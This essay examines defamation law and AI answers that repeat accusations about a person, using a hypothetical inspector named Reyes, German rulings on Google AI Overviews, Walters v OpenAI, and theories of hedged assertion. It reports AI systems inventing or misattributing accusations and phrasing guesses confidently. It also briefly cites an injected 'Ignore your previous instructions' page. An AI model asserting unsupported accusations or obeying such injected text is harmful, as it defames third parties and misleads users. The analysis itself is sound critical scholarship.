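English law calls the defence reportage. In *Roberts v Gable*, two factions of the British National Party had accused each other's members of stealing money collected at a rally. The magazine *Searchlight*, which opposed the party, reported the quarrel, including an allegation that two brothers had threatened to "kneecap, torture and kill" their rivals. Its writer, Gerry Gable, believed the allegations against the brothers and hadn't asked them for comment. The Court of Appeal nevertheless found for the magazine, because the article as a whole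 reported that the factions were making the allegations, without presenting them as true. Lord Justice Ward saw no conflict with the repetition rule. That rule determines what a defendant must prove if he claims his words were true, whereas reportage is a privilege that can protect him even if they were false.

Section 4 of the UK's *Defamation Act 2013* provides a defence for statements on matters of public interest that the defendant reasonably believed it was in the public interest to publish. Under section 4(3), if the statement was part of an accurate and impartial account of a dispute involving the claimant, the court must ignore the defendant's failure to verify it when judging whether that belief was reasonable. According to the Act's explanatory notes, verification is unnecessary here because the report gives a balanced picture.

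The flat answer about Reyes doesn't qualify as neutral reportage, because it presents the accusation as fact. "The Gazette reports that she was dismissed" attributes the accusation, but it probably wouldn't qualify either. According to the Digital Media Law Project's summary of the American conditions, the accused must be a public figure or organization, and a bridge inspector probably isn't one. English law doesn't require that, but section 4(3) requires a dispute, and the reliable-source variant contains only one newspaper's accusation. The user also wants to know why Reyes left, so the article matters to them because it may be right. If they had asked what Reyes and the bridge authority were accusing each other of, the answer would be much closer to Gable's article.

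### The wire-service defence

In July 1930, during Prohibition, the *Tampa Morning Tribune* printed a dispatch from the news agency Universal Service about a congressman charged with possessing liquor. According to the dispatch, a John Layne, "described as his secretary", had been indicted with him. This was untrue of Layne, who sued the newspaper for $15,000.

Layne lost in the Supreme Court of Florida (*Layne v. Tribune Co*, 1933). The court accepted that people who repeat a libel normally appear to endorse it. But it reasoned that readers know a local newspaper doesn't write the agency dispatches it prints, and that no newspaper could check them all and still publish promptly. It compared a newspaper that reprints dispatches to a "screen" that reflects other people's words. To win, Layne would have had to show that the newspaper was careless or reckless, or that the story had caused him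 some specific damage.

Although the screen is an image of a conduit, the requirement of care suggests a speaker who did nothing wrong. This idea is clearer in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Appleby v. Daily Hampshire Gazette* (a real newspaper, unconnected with the Gazette that wrote about Reyes). The judge who first heard the case ruled that reprinting a reputable agency's article word for word can't be negligent unless the article is inherently improbable on its face. On this reasoning, the newspaper published a falsehood but was not at fault. This is close to what philosophers call a blameless violation, although courts don't need to decide whether a careful repeater has an excuse for breaking a norm or hasn't broken one.

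Of the four treatments, this one suits the reliable-source variant best. The Gazette is reputable, its article gives no cause for suspicion, and the search found nothing against it. But the Gazette is a newspaper, not a news agency. The *Tribune* also printed "Universal Service" at the start of the dispatch, whereas the chatbot's user may see only a small link. And a provider can't object as convincingly to the burden of checking, because its system can search again within seconds, though in this variant a second search would find nothing.

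The Florida court's reasoning has a weakness that matters for Reyes. The court said that a newspaper might need to check a dispatch that would obviously injure someone if false. A false report that a named man had been indicted seems as clear an example as any, yet the court protected the newspaper.

The table compares two possible answers in the reliable-source variant.

| Legal treatment | Corresponding view of the model | "She was dismissed", with a link | "The Gazette reports that she was dismissed" |
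|---|---|---|---|
| Republication rule | Speaker | The provider answers for the accusation | The provider answers for the accusation |
| Innocent dissemination | Conduit | Probably no protection, because the system wrote the sentence | Probably no protection, for the same reason |
| Neutral reportage | Reporter | No protection | Probably no protection, because there is no public figure or dispute |
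| Wire-service defence | Blameless relayer | Possible protection | A better chance, because the source is plain |

### How a repeater loses protection

A reporter loses the reportage defence by adopting the accusation. In the *Galloway* case, which *Roberts v Gable* discusses, the *Daily Telegraph* had found documents in Baghdad about payments to the British politician George Galloway. It could have published the documents without further allegations, after giving him a fair chance to respond. Instead it alleged that he had taken money for personal gain, which the documents did not clearly say. The court held that the newspaper had "adopted and embellished" the documents.

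Courts decide whether a writer has adopted an allegation by looking at the effect of the whole text, and the writer can't settle the question by saying what he intended. In *Roberts v Gable*, the brothers objected that the article said a rival's letter "explains that it was Roberts who stole the money". "Explains" suggests that the letter was right, but the judges thought that one verb didn't outweigh the rest of the article. Neutral verbs alone are not enough either. The Law Gazette reports a case in which books on police corruption failed to qualify as reportage because the author's approach lacked the necessary balance.

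Rewriting can also defeat the wire-service defence. One condition of the defence, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Wire Service Defense*, is that the republisher must not substantially change the item. The *Detroit Free Press* reprinted an article in which Steve Howe blamed his father's drinking for the family's money problems, and the father sued. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Newspaper escapes liability over wire service story*, the court held that the newspaper had no duty to verify the article, since it had made no substantial change and there was no evidence that it knew of any falsehood.

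AI systems reword almost everything they retrieve, and a small change in wording could add an accusation that the source did not make. If the Gazette had written that Reyes was dismissed "after an audit found falsified records", and the model answered that she was dismissed "for falsifying inspection records", the model would have added the claim that she falsified them.

Notice of doubt also ends protection, but not every objection counts as notice. In *Edwards*, the scientists argued that once Devlin had heard their denials, he had to investigate fully or print nothing. The Second Circuit replied that people accused in a heated public dispute nearly always deny the charge, so a denial alone does little to show that the charge is false. It also pointed out that, as everyone conceded, the newspaper would have been safe from liability if Devlin had never asked for the scientists' views. Treating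 every denial as notice would therefore give reporters a reason not to ask accused people for their response.

AI providers could face a similar incentive. In the contradicted-source variant, the second page gives the system a reason for doubt. If the developer's limit on retrieved text cuts that page off, the system lacks this information and may have no "reason to know" under the Restatement's definition. A provider that could rely on this test alone would be better protected if its system read less. The 1996 Act avoids this problem by also requiring reasonable care.

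### What carries over to honesty

Defamation law protects Reyes, so a model can often breach the honesty it owes the user without defaming Reyes. If the Gazette had falsely reported that Reyes won an engineering prize, a model that repeated this would mislead the user without defaming anyone. If the model flatly repeats the anonymous blog's accusation and it happens to be true, Reyes has no claim in defamation, but the user has still received a serious accusation based on worthless evidence.

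The republication rule is also a poor guide to what honest speakers should say, because attribution affects honesty even when it doesn't prevent liability. A model that writes "The Gazette reports that she was dismissed, but I found no confirmation" discloses its source and the lack of confirmation. The rule may still make the provider liable, because the accusation can hurt Reyes however carefully the model attributes it.

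Neutral reportage has the opposite defect. An American reporter's private views don't affect the privilege, so he can have it while hiding serious doubts. *Newsworthy accusations and the privilege of neutral reportage* objects that it encourages journalists to report facts truthfully "without regard for the truth about the facts". In the conflict-with-training variant, a model could accurately report the Gazette's accusation but leave out its own information that Reyes retired, and the user would reasonably feel misled. In a House of Lords judgment quoted in *Roberts v Gable*, Baroness Hale advised publishers who don't believe what they report to make this clear, which is better advice for a chatbot than the American rule.

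Much of the law is also about who should bear a loss, and that isn't always the person who deserves blame. Under traditional English law, a defendant could be liable for repeating a claim he sincerely believed. An American public official can't recover damages from a newspaper that was merely careless, because the Supreme Court wanted to leave room for vigorous public debate. Its decision doesn't make carelessness acceptable. Similarly, a court or legislature might decide that a provider should compensate Reyes because it profits from the service and can spread the cost, even if its system answered with all reasonable care.

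Some of the law's distinctions are still useful because they concern things the hearer also relies on. The test for adoption depends on the effect of the words on a reader, so it suits AI systems well: no one has to find out what a model intended. If ordinary users take the linked sentence as a claim about Reyes, the provider can't make it a mere report by explaining that the system was only designed to summarise.

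The rule about rewriting carries over for a similar reason. A relayer's excuse is that it trusted a good source, which covers only what the source said. If a model adds that Reyes was the culprit, the Gazette's reputation gives the user no reason to believe the addition. Reasons for doubt also limit the excuse. The Gazette's reputation may justify relying on its article when nothing contradicts it. But once the model has retrieved the bridge authority's announcement that Reyes retired, that reputation no longer excuses an unqualified accusation, whether Reyes or the user complains.

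## How courts have classified AI answers

The most detailed court decisions on AI answers come from Germany, where people can stop a false and damaging statement about them without proving that anyone was at fault. They can act against any *Störer* (interferer), meaning anyone who directly causes the harm or willingly contributes to it. The Federal Court of Justice treats the operator of an ordinary search engine as an indirect interferer because it only helps users find other people's pages. The operator must act only after someone points out an obvious violation. It loses this protection if it adopts the content as its own, so a German court has to decide whether an AI answer is the operator's own statement or a display of what others have said.

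### Munich: the overview as Google's own statement

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), granted two related publishers an injunction against Google (26 O 869/26). The publishers had complained about AI Overviews that appeared when someone searched for their online shop together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested. Overviews from 20 and 26 January both began "Ja" (yes), connected the publishers with other firms, described how the supposed scam worked and advised readers what to do. The first also said that the shop was known for dubious business practices. The overviews cited a law firm's warning, but it concerned a different company and did not mention the publishers.

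Google argued that it had only displayed information from third parties. The court disagreed, partly because the overviews answered the query with a yes, summarised the results in their own words, and organised them in a way that none of the cited pages did (paragraph 34). The court reasoned that Google had to answer for what the AI produced because Google had introduced it and only Google could influence its algorithms. "Above all", it said in paragraph 35, the overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, which did not connect the publishers with the other firms.

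These two reasons differ greatly in scope. Nearly every AI Overview has its own wording and structure, so the argument from form would make Google responsible for almost all of them. The argument from content covers only overviews that add something not found in their sources. The overviews in this case had their own form and also added content, so the court didn't have to decide whether form alone would have been enough.

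Google also argued that the links let users see where the information came from and check it. In paragraph 43 the court accepted that users could check, and might even know they should. But people remain liable for a false statement even if further research would refute it. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, because some readers see only the front page. The overviews likewise made sense by themselves and contained no warning that they might be unreliable. The court added that if users had to open every link anyway, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

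The court left open whether Google must check an overview only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form. Google could then have compared the overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them, according to paragraph 45, but it didn't. The court also refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Such a limit might leave people with no remedy against an invented claim, since they can't sue the linked pages' writers for something those writers never said.

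The court made no finding of negligence. As paragraph 31 explains, an interferer's liability does not depend on fault, and the publishers wanted Google to stop making the claims, not to pay damages. The judgment does not depend on belief either. The court classified "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion, which German constitutional law protects strongly even when it is unreasonable. But it gave little weight to Google's interest in expressing this opinion, because an algorithm had generated it and it expressed no one's conviction. The court also found that the opinion rested on false facts. Google had therefore made a statement of its own that expressed a view no one held, which philosophers who think assertion requires belief would find hard to accept.

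### Claims that may have come from customer reviews

Google defended some of the accusations by pointing to complaints on review sites and forums, such as those from customers who said they had paid for subscriptions they never received. The court still barred Google from claiming that the publishers failed to unlock digital content after payment, ignored written enquiries, or kept demanding money from people who had already paid. Because these claims were damaging, Google had to make a credible case that they were true, and reviews by unknown users weren't enough. Google hadn't shown that it or its AI had checked them at all.

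Google also couldn't avoid liability by saying that it had only linked to other people's statements. It had used the reviews to make claims in words that the reviews did not contain, and the court held in paragraph 81 that Google had adopted those claims by doing so.

This part of the judgment comes closest to a ruling on relayed content. It resembles the weak-source variant of the Reyes case, in which a model turns an anonymous accusation into a flat assertion. But the court said only that the claims in the overviews might derive from some of the reviews, not that the overviews had reproduced the reviews accurately. It also treated the claims as untrue because Google had failed to support them, without establishing how the publishers had treated their customers.

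The burden of proof also favoured Google on the disputed claim that the publishers worked with a debt-collection company. The court didn't consider the claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had offered no evidence against it, so the court did not forbid the claim.

By the time of the judgment, Google's system was producing a different overview, which warned users not to confuse the shop with a dubious company. The court still granted the injunction because the old claims could reappear and Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty. Sonntagsblatt's *Landgericht München* reported that the decision was not yet final when the court announced it. Search Engine Journal writes that Google announced an appeal and then settled before a higher court could rule. But its source for the settlement is The Decoder, and it cites no court document for it, so the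 settlement remains unconfirmed.

### Berlin: the overview as a new kind of search result

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) described the same product very differently (52 O 62/26 eV). A perfume company claimed that Google was infringing its trademarks and competing unfairly because AI Overviews, and answers in Google's conversational AI Mode, named cheaper imitations of its perfumes. A user who asked for "Duftzwillinge" (scent twins) of a brand received a list of sellers with links to their websites.

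The trademark claim could succeed only if Google controlled how the brand names appeared and used them in its own commercial communication, and the court found that it did neither. In the court's view, a reasonably attentive user recognises an overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. The links, the previews and the overview's position above the ordinary results make this clear, so Google doesn't have to distance itself from the text. The court thought this would hold even if the AI did not expressly mention the page it was summarising. The unfair-competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume seller are not competitors.

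The Berlin judgment supports reading a linked sentence as shorthand for "according to this page", at least in trademark law. But a user who understands that an overview has sources still doesn't know whether a particular claim appears in them. This matters more for an accusation, which the user can believe and repeat without opening a source, than for a list of perfume sellers, where anyone who wants to buy from one has to visit its website.

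The two judgments don't necessarily contradict each other, according to a comparison in the law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026). Both courts ask whether a reasonable user would see a search format or an independent statement by the provider. The Munich overviews made accusations and gave advice, whereas the Berlin texts largely stayed within the search results. This may well explain the different outcomes, but the courts also disagree about how much control Google has. The Munich court held Google responsible because only Google could influence the algorithms. The Berlin court found that Google had no decisive influence on the content, which depended on what third parties had published and how well it matched the query. The Munich court's description seems more accurate, because Google built the system that selected the perfume sellers, even though it probably didn't choose any particular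 one.

*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by Grünecker, another law firm, favours the Berlin approach. Search engines have always used automated processes to organise information, and Grünecker doubts that summarising it in natural language should automatically make the operator responsible. Operators might also suppress too much if every answer counted as their own statement. That concern is reasonable, because a search engine that blocked all answers about misconduct would hide true accusations along with false ones. But as Grünecker acknowledges, the Munich court did not impose a general duty to monitor answers. Checking an answer after a specific complaint is a much smaller burden.

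### Aachen: a doctor confused with another professor

On 24 September 2026, the regional court in Aachen decided a case (8 O 268/26) about a mistake very like the one about Reyes. A doctor had left his posts as chief physician and professor at a university hospital at the end of June. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that when someone searched for his name with the word "Freistellung" (suspension from duties), AI Mode answered that he had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment cases. These things had happened to a different former professor.

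The doctor explained the mistake to Google on 28 August, the day he learned of it. Google refused to act, and a formal demand from his lawyer in September achieved nothing. The court then prohibited three versions of the answer. According to Search Engine Journal, it did so without first hearing from Google, which can still challenge the order.

According to Pfitzer, the court followed the Munich judgment. It found that AI Mode had produced new statements by combining other people's content, and that Google could have checked them against the sources. It also found that Google knew about the problem, because the doctor had written to it twice. The court even thought that Google's own AI would have identified the answer as false if Google had given it his objections.

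That would be a risky way to check an answer, because a model that withdraws claims whenever someone objects would withdraw true ones as readily as false ones. The court had better evidence, since the doctor had given a sworn statement and the judges knew that the criminal case had been against someone else. An operator may not have access to court records, but it can at least check whether the pages it relied on are about the right person.

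Search Engine Journal calls this kind of mistake entity conflation. A system retrieves pages that match a person's name, job, institution or a recent event, then writes a single account from them. If two people share enough of these details, it may merge them. The article also speculates that an unexplained departure makes this more likely, because the system looks for a reason and may use someone else's. The article offers no evidence about how AI Mode works internally, but the guess fits the unsupported-addition variant, in which the model attributes Reyes's departure to another inspector's misconduct.

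### Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm

A group of doctors asked the regional court in Frankfurt to stop an AI Overview about penis enlargement, which wrongly stated that surgeons sever a hidden part of the penis and move it outwards. The doctors argued under competition law that Google was abusing its market power and drawing visitors away from their websites. heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the court rejected the application on 10 September 2025 (2-06 O 271/25). The court thought that a false overview could in principle unreasonably obstruct competitors, but that this one was not serious enough when read as a whole. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit* also quotes the finding that the overview was "ultimately not false" in its full context. The court left open whether the text was Google's own statement or a collection of other people's information.

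Later that month the regional court in Hamburg ruled against Google over an overview that attributed harsh criticism of a company to its customers. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reports that Google had ignored the company's request to remove the claim and could not produce sound sources for it in court. The court attributed the overview directly to Google but didn't make it liable for every error. Google must respond once the person or company affected gives specific proof that a claim is false. The ruling combines the Munich view of who is speaking with something like the older rule for search engines.

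Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, adds another Hamburg decision, about a chatbot's fabrication, and a ruling by the higher regional court in Hamm that imposed a similar duty under unfair-competition law. He thinks the German courts are converging on the view that an AI system's output counts as the company's own statement. That overstates their agreement, because he counts the Frankfurt decision, which left the question open, and does not mention the Berlin decision. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so Germany's highest civil court may rule on AI output even if the Munich case has ended.

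### The North American cases

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. A journalist had given ChatGPT a link to the complaint in a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link, but when the journalist tried again, it wrote that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The real complaint had nothing to do with Walters. The journalist soon established that the accusation was false and never published it.

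The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and its earlier statement that it couldn't open the link. It also found that Walters had neither shown negligence nor suffered actual damage. The Munich court gave much less weight to what users know about AI, but it was considering an average reader of a public search page, who might read an accusation above the search results very differently from a sceptical journalist who has the real complaint.

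*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned harm to the user. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket and linked to a page on the airline's website. According to that page, passengers could not claim the reduction after travelling. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal when it refused to pay.

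Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The link didn't help the airline, since a customer had no reason to think that one part of its website was more reliable than another. That reasoning is easiest to apply to a company's statements about its own policies, because a search engine that relays a newspaper article can't check the article against its own records.

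Two suits against Google involve accusations closer to the one against Reyes. The activist Robby Starbuck claims that Google's AI systems falsely linked him to sexual assault and cited sources that didn't exist. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware court refused to dismiss his case. At that stage American courts generally assume that the claimant's allegations are true, so the refusal doesn't establish that Google is liable. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued over an AI Overview. The company says the overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that the cited pages didn't support this. Search Engine Journal notes that no American court has directly ruled on whether Section 230 covers text that a model writes.

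### Unsupported additions and faithful relay

Most of the answers that led to liability said something their sources did not.

| Decision | Disputed claim | Relation to the sources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, 2026 | Publishers run scams and have links to dubious firms | The main claims were in no linked page; others may have come from anonymous reviews | Injunction against Google |
| Aachen, 2026 | A doctor was suspended and convicted | The facts concerned another man | Injunction against Google |
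| Hamburg, 29 September 2025 | Customers harshly criticised a company | Google produced no sound source | Injunction against Google |
| *Moffatt*, 2024 | Travellers can claim a reduced fare afterwards | The linked page contradicted the claim | Damages against Air Canada |
| *Walters*, 2025 | A radio host embezzled money | ChatGPT invented the contents of a complaint | Judgment for OpenAI |
| Berlin, 2026 | Certain sellers offer imitations of branded perfumes | Reportedly close to the linked pages | Claims against Google failed |
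| Frankfurt, 2025 | Surgeons sever and move part of the penis | Not decisive | Application against Google failed |

The Berlin case appears to be the one where the summary accurately repeated what other sites said. Search Engine Journal writes that it did, but the judgment contains no express finding on this. The court didn't need one, because an accurate sentence can still infringe a trademark. The perfume company's case also didn't depend on the linked pages being false.

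None of these courts decided a defamation claim over an answer that faithfully relayed a false source, as in the reliable-source variant. The Munich court's main reason wouldn't apply to that answer, because the Gazette did report that Reyes was dismissed. The court's worry about leaving people without a remedy would also be weaker, since Reyes could sue the newspaper. And if the provider compared the answer with the article, as the Munich and Aachen courts expected Google to do, it would find that the two matched.

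Reyes could still rely on what the Munich court said about form and the customer reviews. The model restated the accusation in its own words and presented it as fact, so a court could hold that the provider adopted it and must show it is true. On that reasoning she would probably get an injunction. A court that followed the Berlin court might instead treat the answer as a search result and require the provider to act only after she pointed out a clear violation.

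A complaint about a false claim that an AI system accurately relayed from its source would also need different evidence. The publishers in Munich could point to sources that didn't mention them, but Reyes would have to show that the source itself was wrong, perhaps with a letter from the bridge authority confirming her retirement. The Hamburg requirement of specific proof suits her case better than a comparison of the answer with its sources.

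It is less clear how a German court would treat "The Gazette reports that she was dismissed". That answer doesn't open with a confident yes and it attributes the claim to the Gazette, so it avoids two things the Munich court criticised. But the Munich injunction forbids Google from asserting or disseminating the false claims, and an attributed report can still spread an accusation.

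## Hedging and what an honest answer says

A speaker who isn't sure why Reyes left her post can still say that she was "probably" dismissed. "Probably" is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim. *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) divides English hedges into two groups. Attitudinal hedges, such as "I think" or "if I'm not mistaken", express a weak attitude towards the claim. Evidential hedges, such as "apparently" or "reportedly", indicate a kind of evidence that people usually regard as unreliable. Not every qualifier is a hedge, since "Frankly, she was dismissed" is as firm as "She was dismissed".

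Hedges go naturally with admissions of ignorance. "She was dismissed, I believe, but I don't know that she was" sounds fine, though it would be absurd without "I believe". Hedges go badly with claims to knowledge. "She was dismissed, I believe; indeed, I know that she was" is odd, because someone who knows has no reason to hedge. Benton and van Elswyk take this as evidence for the knowledge norm. If people hedge when they fall short of knowledge, then a flat assertion presumably requires knowledge. But people who lack knowledge don't always hedge, as when Liam made a flat guess about dinner.

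### A weaker claim or a weaker act

A hedge might change what the speaker asserts. "She was probably dismissed" would then be a full assertion that her dismissal is probable, which a careful speaker could know without knowing that she was dismissed. Alternatively, the hedge might leave the original claim, that she was dismissed, unchanged but make the speech act weaker and closer to conjecture.

Benton and van Elswyk show that an answer containing "probably" can be about probability or about what happened, depending on the question. If someone asks "Who probably left the party?", the answer "Jane probably left" is about probability, and anyone who disagrees has to argue that her leaving is improbable. If the question is "Who left the party?", the same answer puts Jane forward as the person who left, so someone can object, "That's false. Only Jack left."

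The user asked why Reyes left, not what was probable. So if the model answers "She was probably dismissed", someone can fairly reply "That's false, she retired". The model can't defend its answer by showing that the evidence made a dismissal probable. That evidence may excuse the model, but the model should still withdraw the suggestion.

Benton and van Elswyk propose that the commitment is weaker because a speaker's responsibility depends on how strong a position the speaker claims to be in. Someone who claims to know something takes on more responsibility than someone who claims to suspect it. *Hedging in discourse*, by van Elswyk, adds that a plain declarative signals by default that the speaker knows, and that a hedge instead signals that the speaker, or someone else, is in a weaker position. The words "or someone else" allow the account to cover "reportedly", which refers to the Gazette's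 position rather than the model's.

If a hedged statement were still an assertion, the knowledge norm would forbid "Jane, I guess, left the party" whenever the speaker was only guessing. Yet the speaker openly says it is a guess and seems to have done nothing wrong. Sanford Goldberg suggests that such statements are assertions only by courtesy, because the speaker is trying to be helpful. Benton and van Elswyk reply that announcing a violation doesn't stop it from being one. A defender of the knowledge norm does better to treat guesses and conjectures as separate acts with weaker requirements, although there might then be as many kinds of act as degrees of confidence.

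Rachel McKinnon's norm avoids that problem because it requires only supportive reasons and a suitable context, so it could cover both hedged and flat statements. But then it is unclear what a speaker gains by hedging, and a provider that adopted such a norm would have little reason to make its system write "reportedly".

A hedged claim still needs evidence. In *Hedged testimony*, Van Elswyk argues that a hedge reduces the speaker's responsibility and also changes which attitude the hearer is entitled to form. A user who reads "She was probably dismissed" might be entitled to think it likely, but not to believe it outright. If the model has no evidence that she was dismissed, it shouldn't invite even the weaker attitude, so adding "probably" to its unsupported addition would not be enough.

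### Confidence and checking

The answer "I found one report that she was dismissed and could not confirm it" describes the evidence and lets the user draw a conclusion, whereas "She was probably dismissed" gives only the conclusion. A user who knows that the Gazette has confused people before can make use of the first answer but not the second.

The difference matters even more when someone consults two chatbots. If both answer "probably", the user may take this as two independent opinions, even though both chatbots have read the same article. If both name the Gazette, the user can see that there is only one source.

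A model is well placed to say accurately what it has checked, because the record of its searches may be in its input. But a statement about checking is itself a flat assertion and can be false. For example, "I could not confirm it" implies that the model tried. If it ran one query, opened the Gazette and stopped, it should write "I found one report and have not checked it further."

### What a second source adds

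Suppose the clerk starts out thinking it as likely as not that Reyes was dismissed for falsifying records, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that the Gazette is 19 times as likely to print the accusation if it is true as if it is false. The clerk updates the odds by multiplying:

> new odds = old odds × 19

The odds are now 19 to 1, which is a probability of 19/20, or 95%. A second, equally reliable newspaper that did its own reporting would multiply them by 19 again. That gives 361 to 1, or about 99.7%. If the second newspaper copied the Gazette, it would have printed the story whether or not it was true, so the probability stays at 95%.

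The second multiplication is correct only if the second paper's chance of error doesn't depend on whether the Gazette was wrong. Two reporters who misread the same confusing press release haven't made independent errors, even if neither has seen the other's article.

Starting from even odds also favors the accusation. If only one departing inspector in 20 had been dismissed for falsifying records, the odds would start at 1 to 19. The Gazette's article would bring them to even, and the probability would reach 95% only with the second independent report.

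A system that gave 1,000 flat answers of this kind would state about 50 falsehoods at 95% and about three at 99.7%. The table shows what the clerk would say under each norm at each level.

| Norm | 50%, no report | 95%, the Gazette alone or with a copy | 99.7%, two independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | "I don't know why she left." | "The Gazette reports that she was dismissed." | "She was dismissed," if that is true |
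| Truth | "I don't know," since a flat answer would be false half the time | The attributed report, unless he accepts about 50 violations in 1,000 | "She was dismissed," with about three violations in 1,000 |
| Belief | "I don't know," unless he believes it anyway | "She was dismissed." | "She was dismissed." |
| Rational credibility, justified belief, reasonable belief | "I don't know." | "She was dismissed," if 95% is enough for a serious accusation; otherwise the attributed report | "She was dismissed." |
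| Mandelkern and Dorst | Perhaps "She was dismissed," in casual conversation | "She was dismissed," in most settings | "She was dismissed." |

The surprising entry for Mandelkern and Dorst is there because the other 50% may be split among retirement, illness and a better job. Dismissal would then be the clerk's best single guess, even though it is no more likely to be true than false.

The entries for the knowledge norm don't follow from the percentages alone, because a very high probability isn't enough for knowledge in the lottery case. But a clerk who is aware that one in 20 such reports is wrong could hardly claim to know, from reading one, that Reyes was dismissed. At 99.7%, the three false answers would still break the norm, although the clerk would have a good excuse for giving them.

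Every norm permits the attributed report when the answer is 95% likely to be correct. A thousand attributed reports would contain no false statements about what the Gazette printed, but about 50 would still suggest a wrong answer. Users who ignored the attribution would be misled as often as they would be by unattributed answers.

### Does the wording match the reliability?

Researchers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. *The Polite Liar* points out that such a model can still mislead people. In its example, a model answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right, but words every answer as "The answer is X." The model is perfectly calibrated, but its users have still read 15 false answers stated as fact.

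The paper suggests that a model should match its wording to its confidence. It would answer without qualification above 90%, add a qualification between 60% and 80%, and begin by stating its uncertainty below 60%. This would improve most trivia answers, but it would also permit an unqualified accusation against Reyes at 95%. A threshold for accusations has to account for the harm as well as the probability.

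*The Polite Liar* attributes unhedged wording to training with human ratings, because raters tend to prefer confident, polished answers to admissions of uncertainty. The paper argues from incentives and doesn't measure current models. Companies also respond to complaints about tone. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". OpenAI evidently regards both as faults, but the notes don't report whether the remaining caveats appear on the less reliable answers.

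An older paper, *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024), did compare a model's wording with its confidence. The model judged whether political statements fact-checked by the website PolitiFact were true and explained its verdicts. The researchers estimated the model's internal certainty and separately scored how assertive each explanation sounded, using a version of GPT-4o they had trained on human ratings. The assertiveness scores agreed well with people's impressions but had very little relation to the model's certainty, and the explanations sounded confident even when the model was unsure.

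Those explanations concerned political claims, not retrieved pages, and newer models may behave differently. Retrieval probably adds another problem, since a single false article left the models in Shah and Ozgur's experiment highly confident in their wrong answers. Even a model whose wording perfectly matched its confidence would then repeat the article's false claim without hedging.

Users also have to interpret hedges. Ghafouri and colleagues review earlier research which found that people attach different probabilities to the same expression depending on the context and their expertise, although the averages for large groups are fairly consistent. One user might read "probably" as 60% and another as 90%. A percentage would remove that ambiguity, but the model would need a good estimate of the Gazette's reliability. The 19 in the example is invented, and a model that wrote "95%" on such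 a basis would be claiming precision it didn't have.

### Hedging everything

A provider could have its system hedge every answer. This would prevent overconfident wording but make the hedges useless. Suppose 500 answers are each 99.7% likely to be true and another 500 are each 60% likely. We should expect about 201 errors, 200 of them in the less reliable half. If the system hedges only those 500, a user with time to check 500 answers can check the hedged ones and find nearly all the errors. If it hedges all 1,000, the user has to choose at random and will find only about 100.

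Uniform hedging can also make people doubt answers they should trust. A user who asks when the library closes and reads "The library may close at 4 p.m." might phone to check, even though the library's own website gives the time. If a few such calls all confirm the answers, the user will probably stop paying attention to the hedges, including the one on the accusation against Reyes.

General notices, such as a line at the bottom of the screen saying that the system can make mistakes, have the same weakness. The library's hours and the accusation carry an identical notice, so it doesn't help readers judge how reliable each one is. It also isn't a hedge in van Elswyk's sense, because it doesn't change what each flat sentence signals.

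A notice might lead users to understand every sentence as a guess if they really do use the product for guesses. But a provider that advertises its system as a way to get answers can't expect users to read those answers as guesses. Benton and van Elswyk's reply to Goldberg applies here too. Announcing in advance that some statements will lack support doesn't supply the support. A notice is still useful for telling new users what kind of system they are using, provided that the system also marks its doubtful answers.

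### The laboratories' written rules

Two leading AI companies have published rules on how their models should handle uncertainty. One of the risks that OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) aims to reduce is almost exactly the Reyes case: "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person". Its remedies include expressing uncertainty, which calls for a hedge, and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions, which seems to favour naming the Gazette and describing the search. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its models don't yet fully follow it.

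The Spec gives its rules different levels of authority. A developer or user has to override a user-level rule explicitly, but context alone can override a guideline. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which covers an earlier edition, lists "Do not lie" as a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" as only a guideline. Under that arrangement, a developer who asked for brisk, one-sentence answers might unintentionally remove the hedge from an accusation. The rule against lying wouldn't prevent this, because a model that relies on the Gazette in good faith isn't lying.

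In the October 2025 edition, search results have no authority by default, so the model should normally not obey a web page that says "Ignore your previous instructions". This rule concerns instructions and doesn't cover whether the model should believe what the page reports about Reyes, so a model could refuse every order in the Gazette's article and still repeat the article's mistake.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec, and says the August 2026 edition clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Premises matter here because if a user asks "Why was Reyes dismissed?", an answer that goes straight to the reasons implies that she was dismissed, even if every sentence is hedged.

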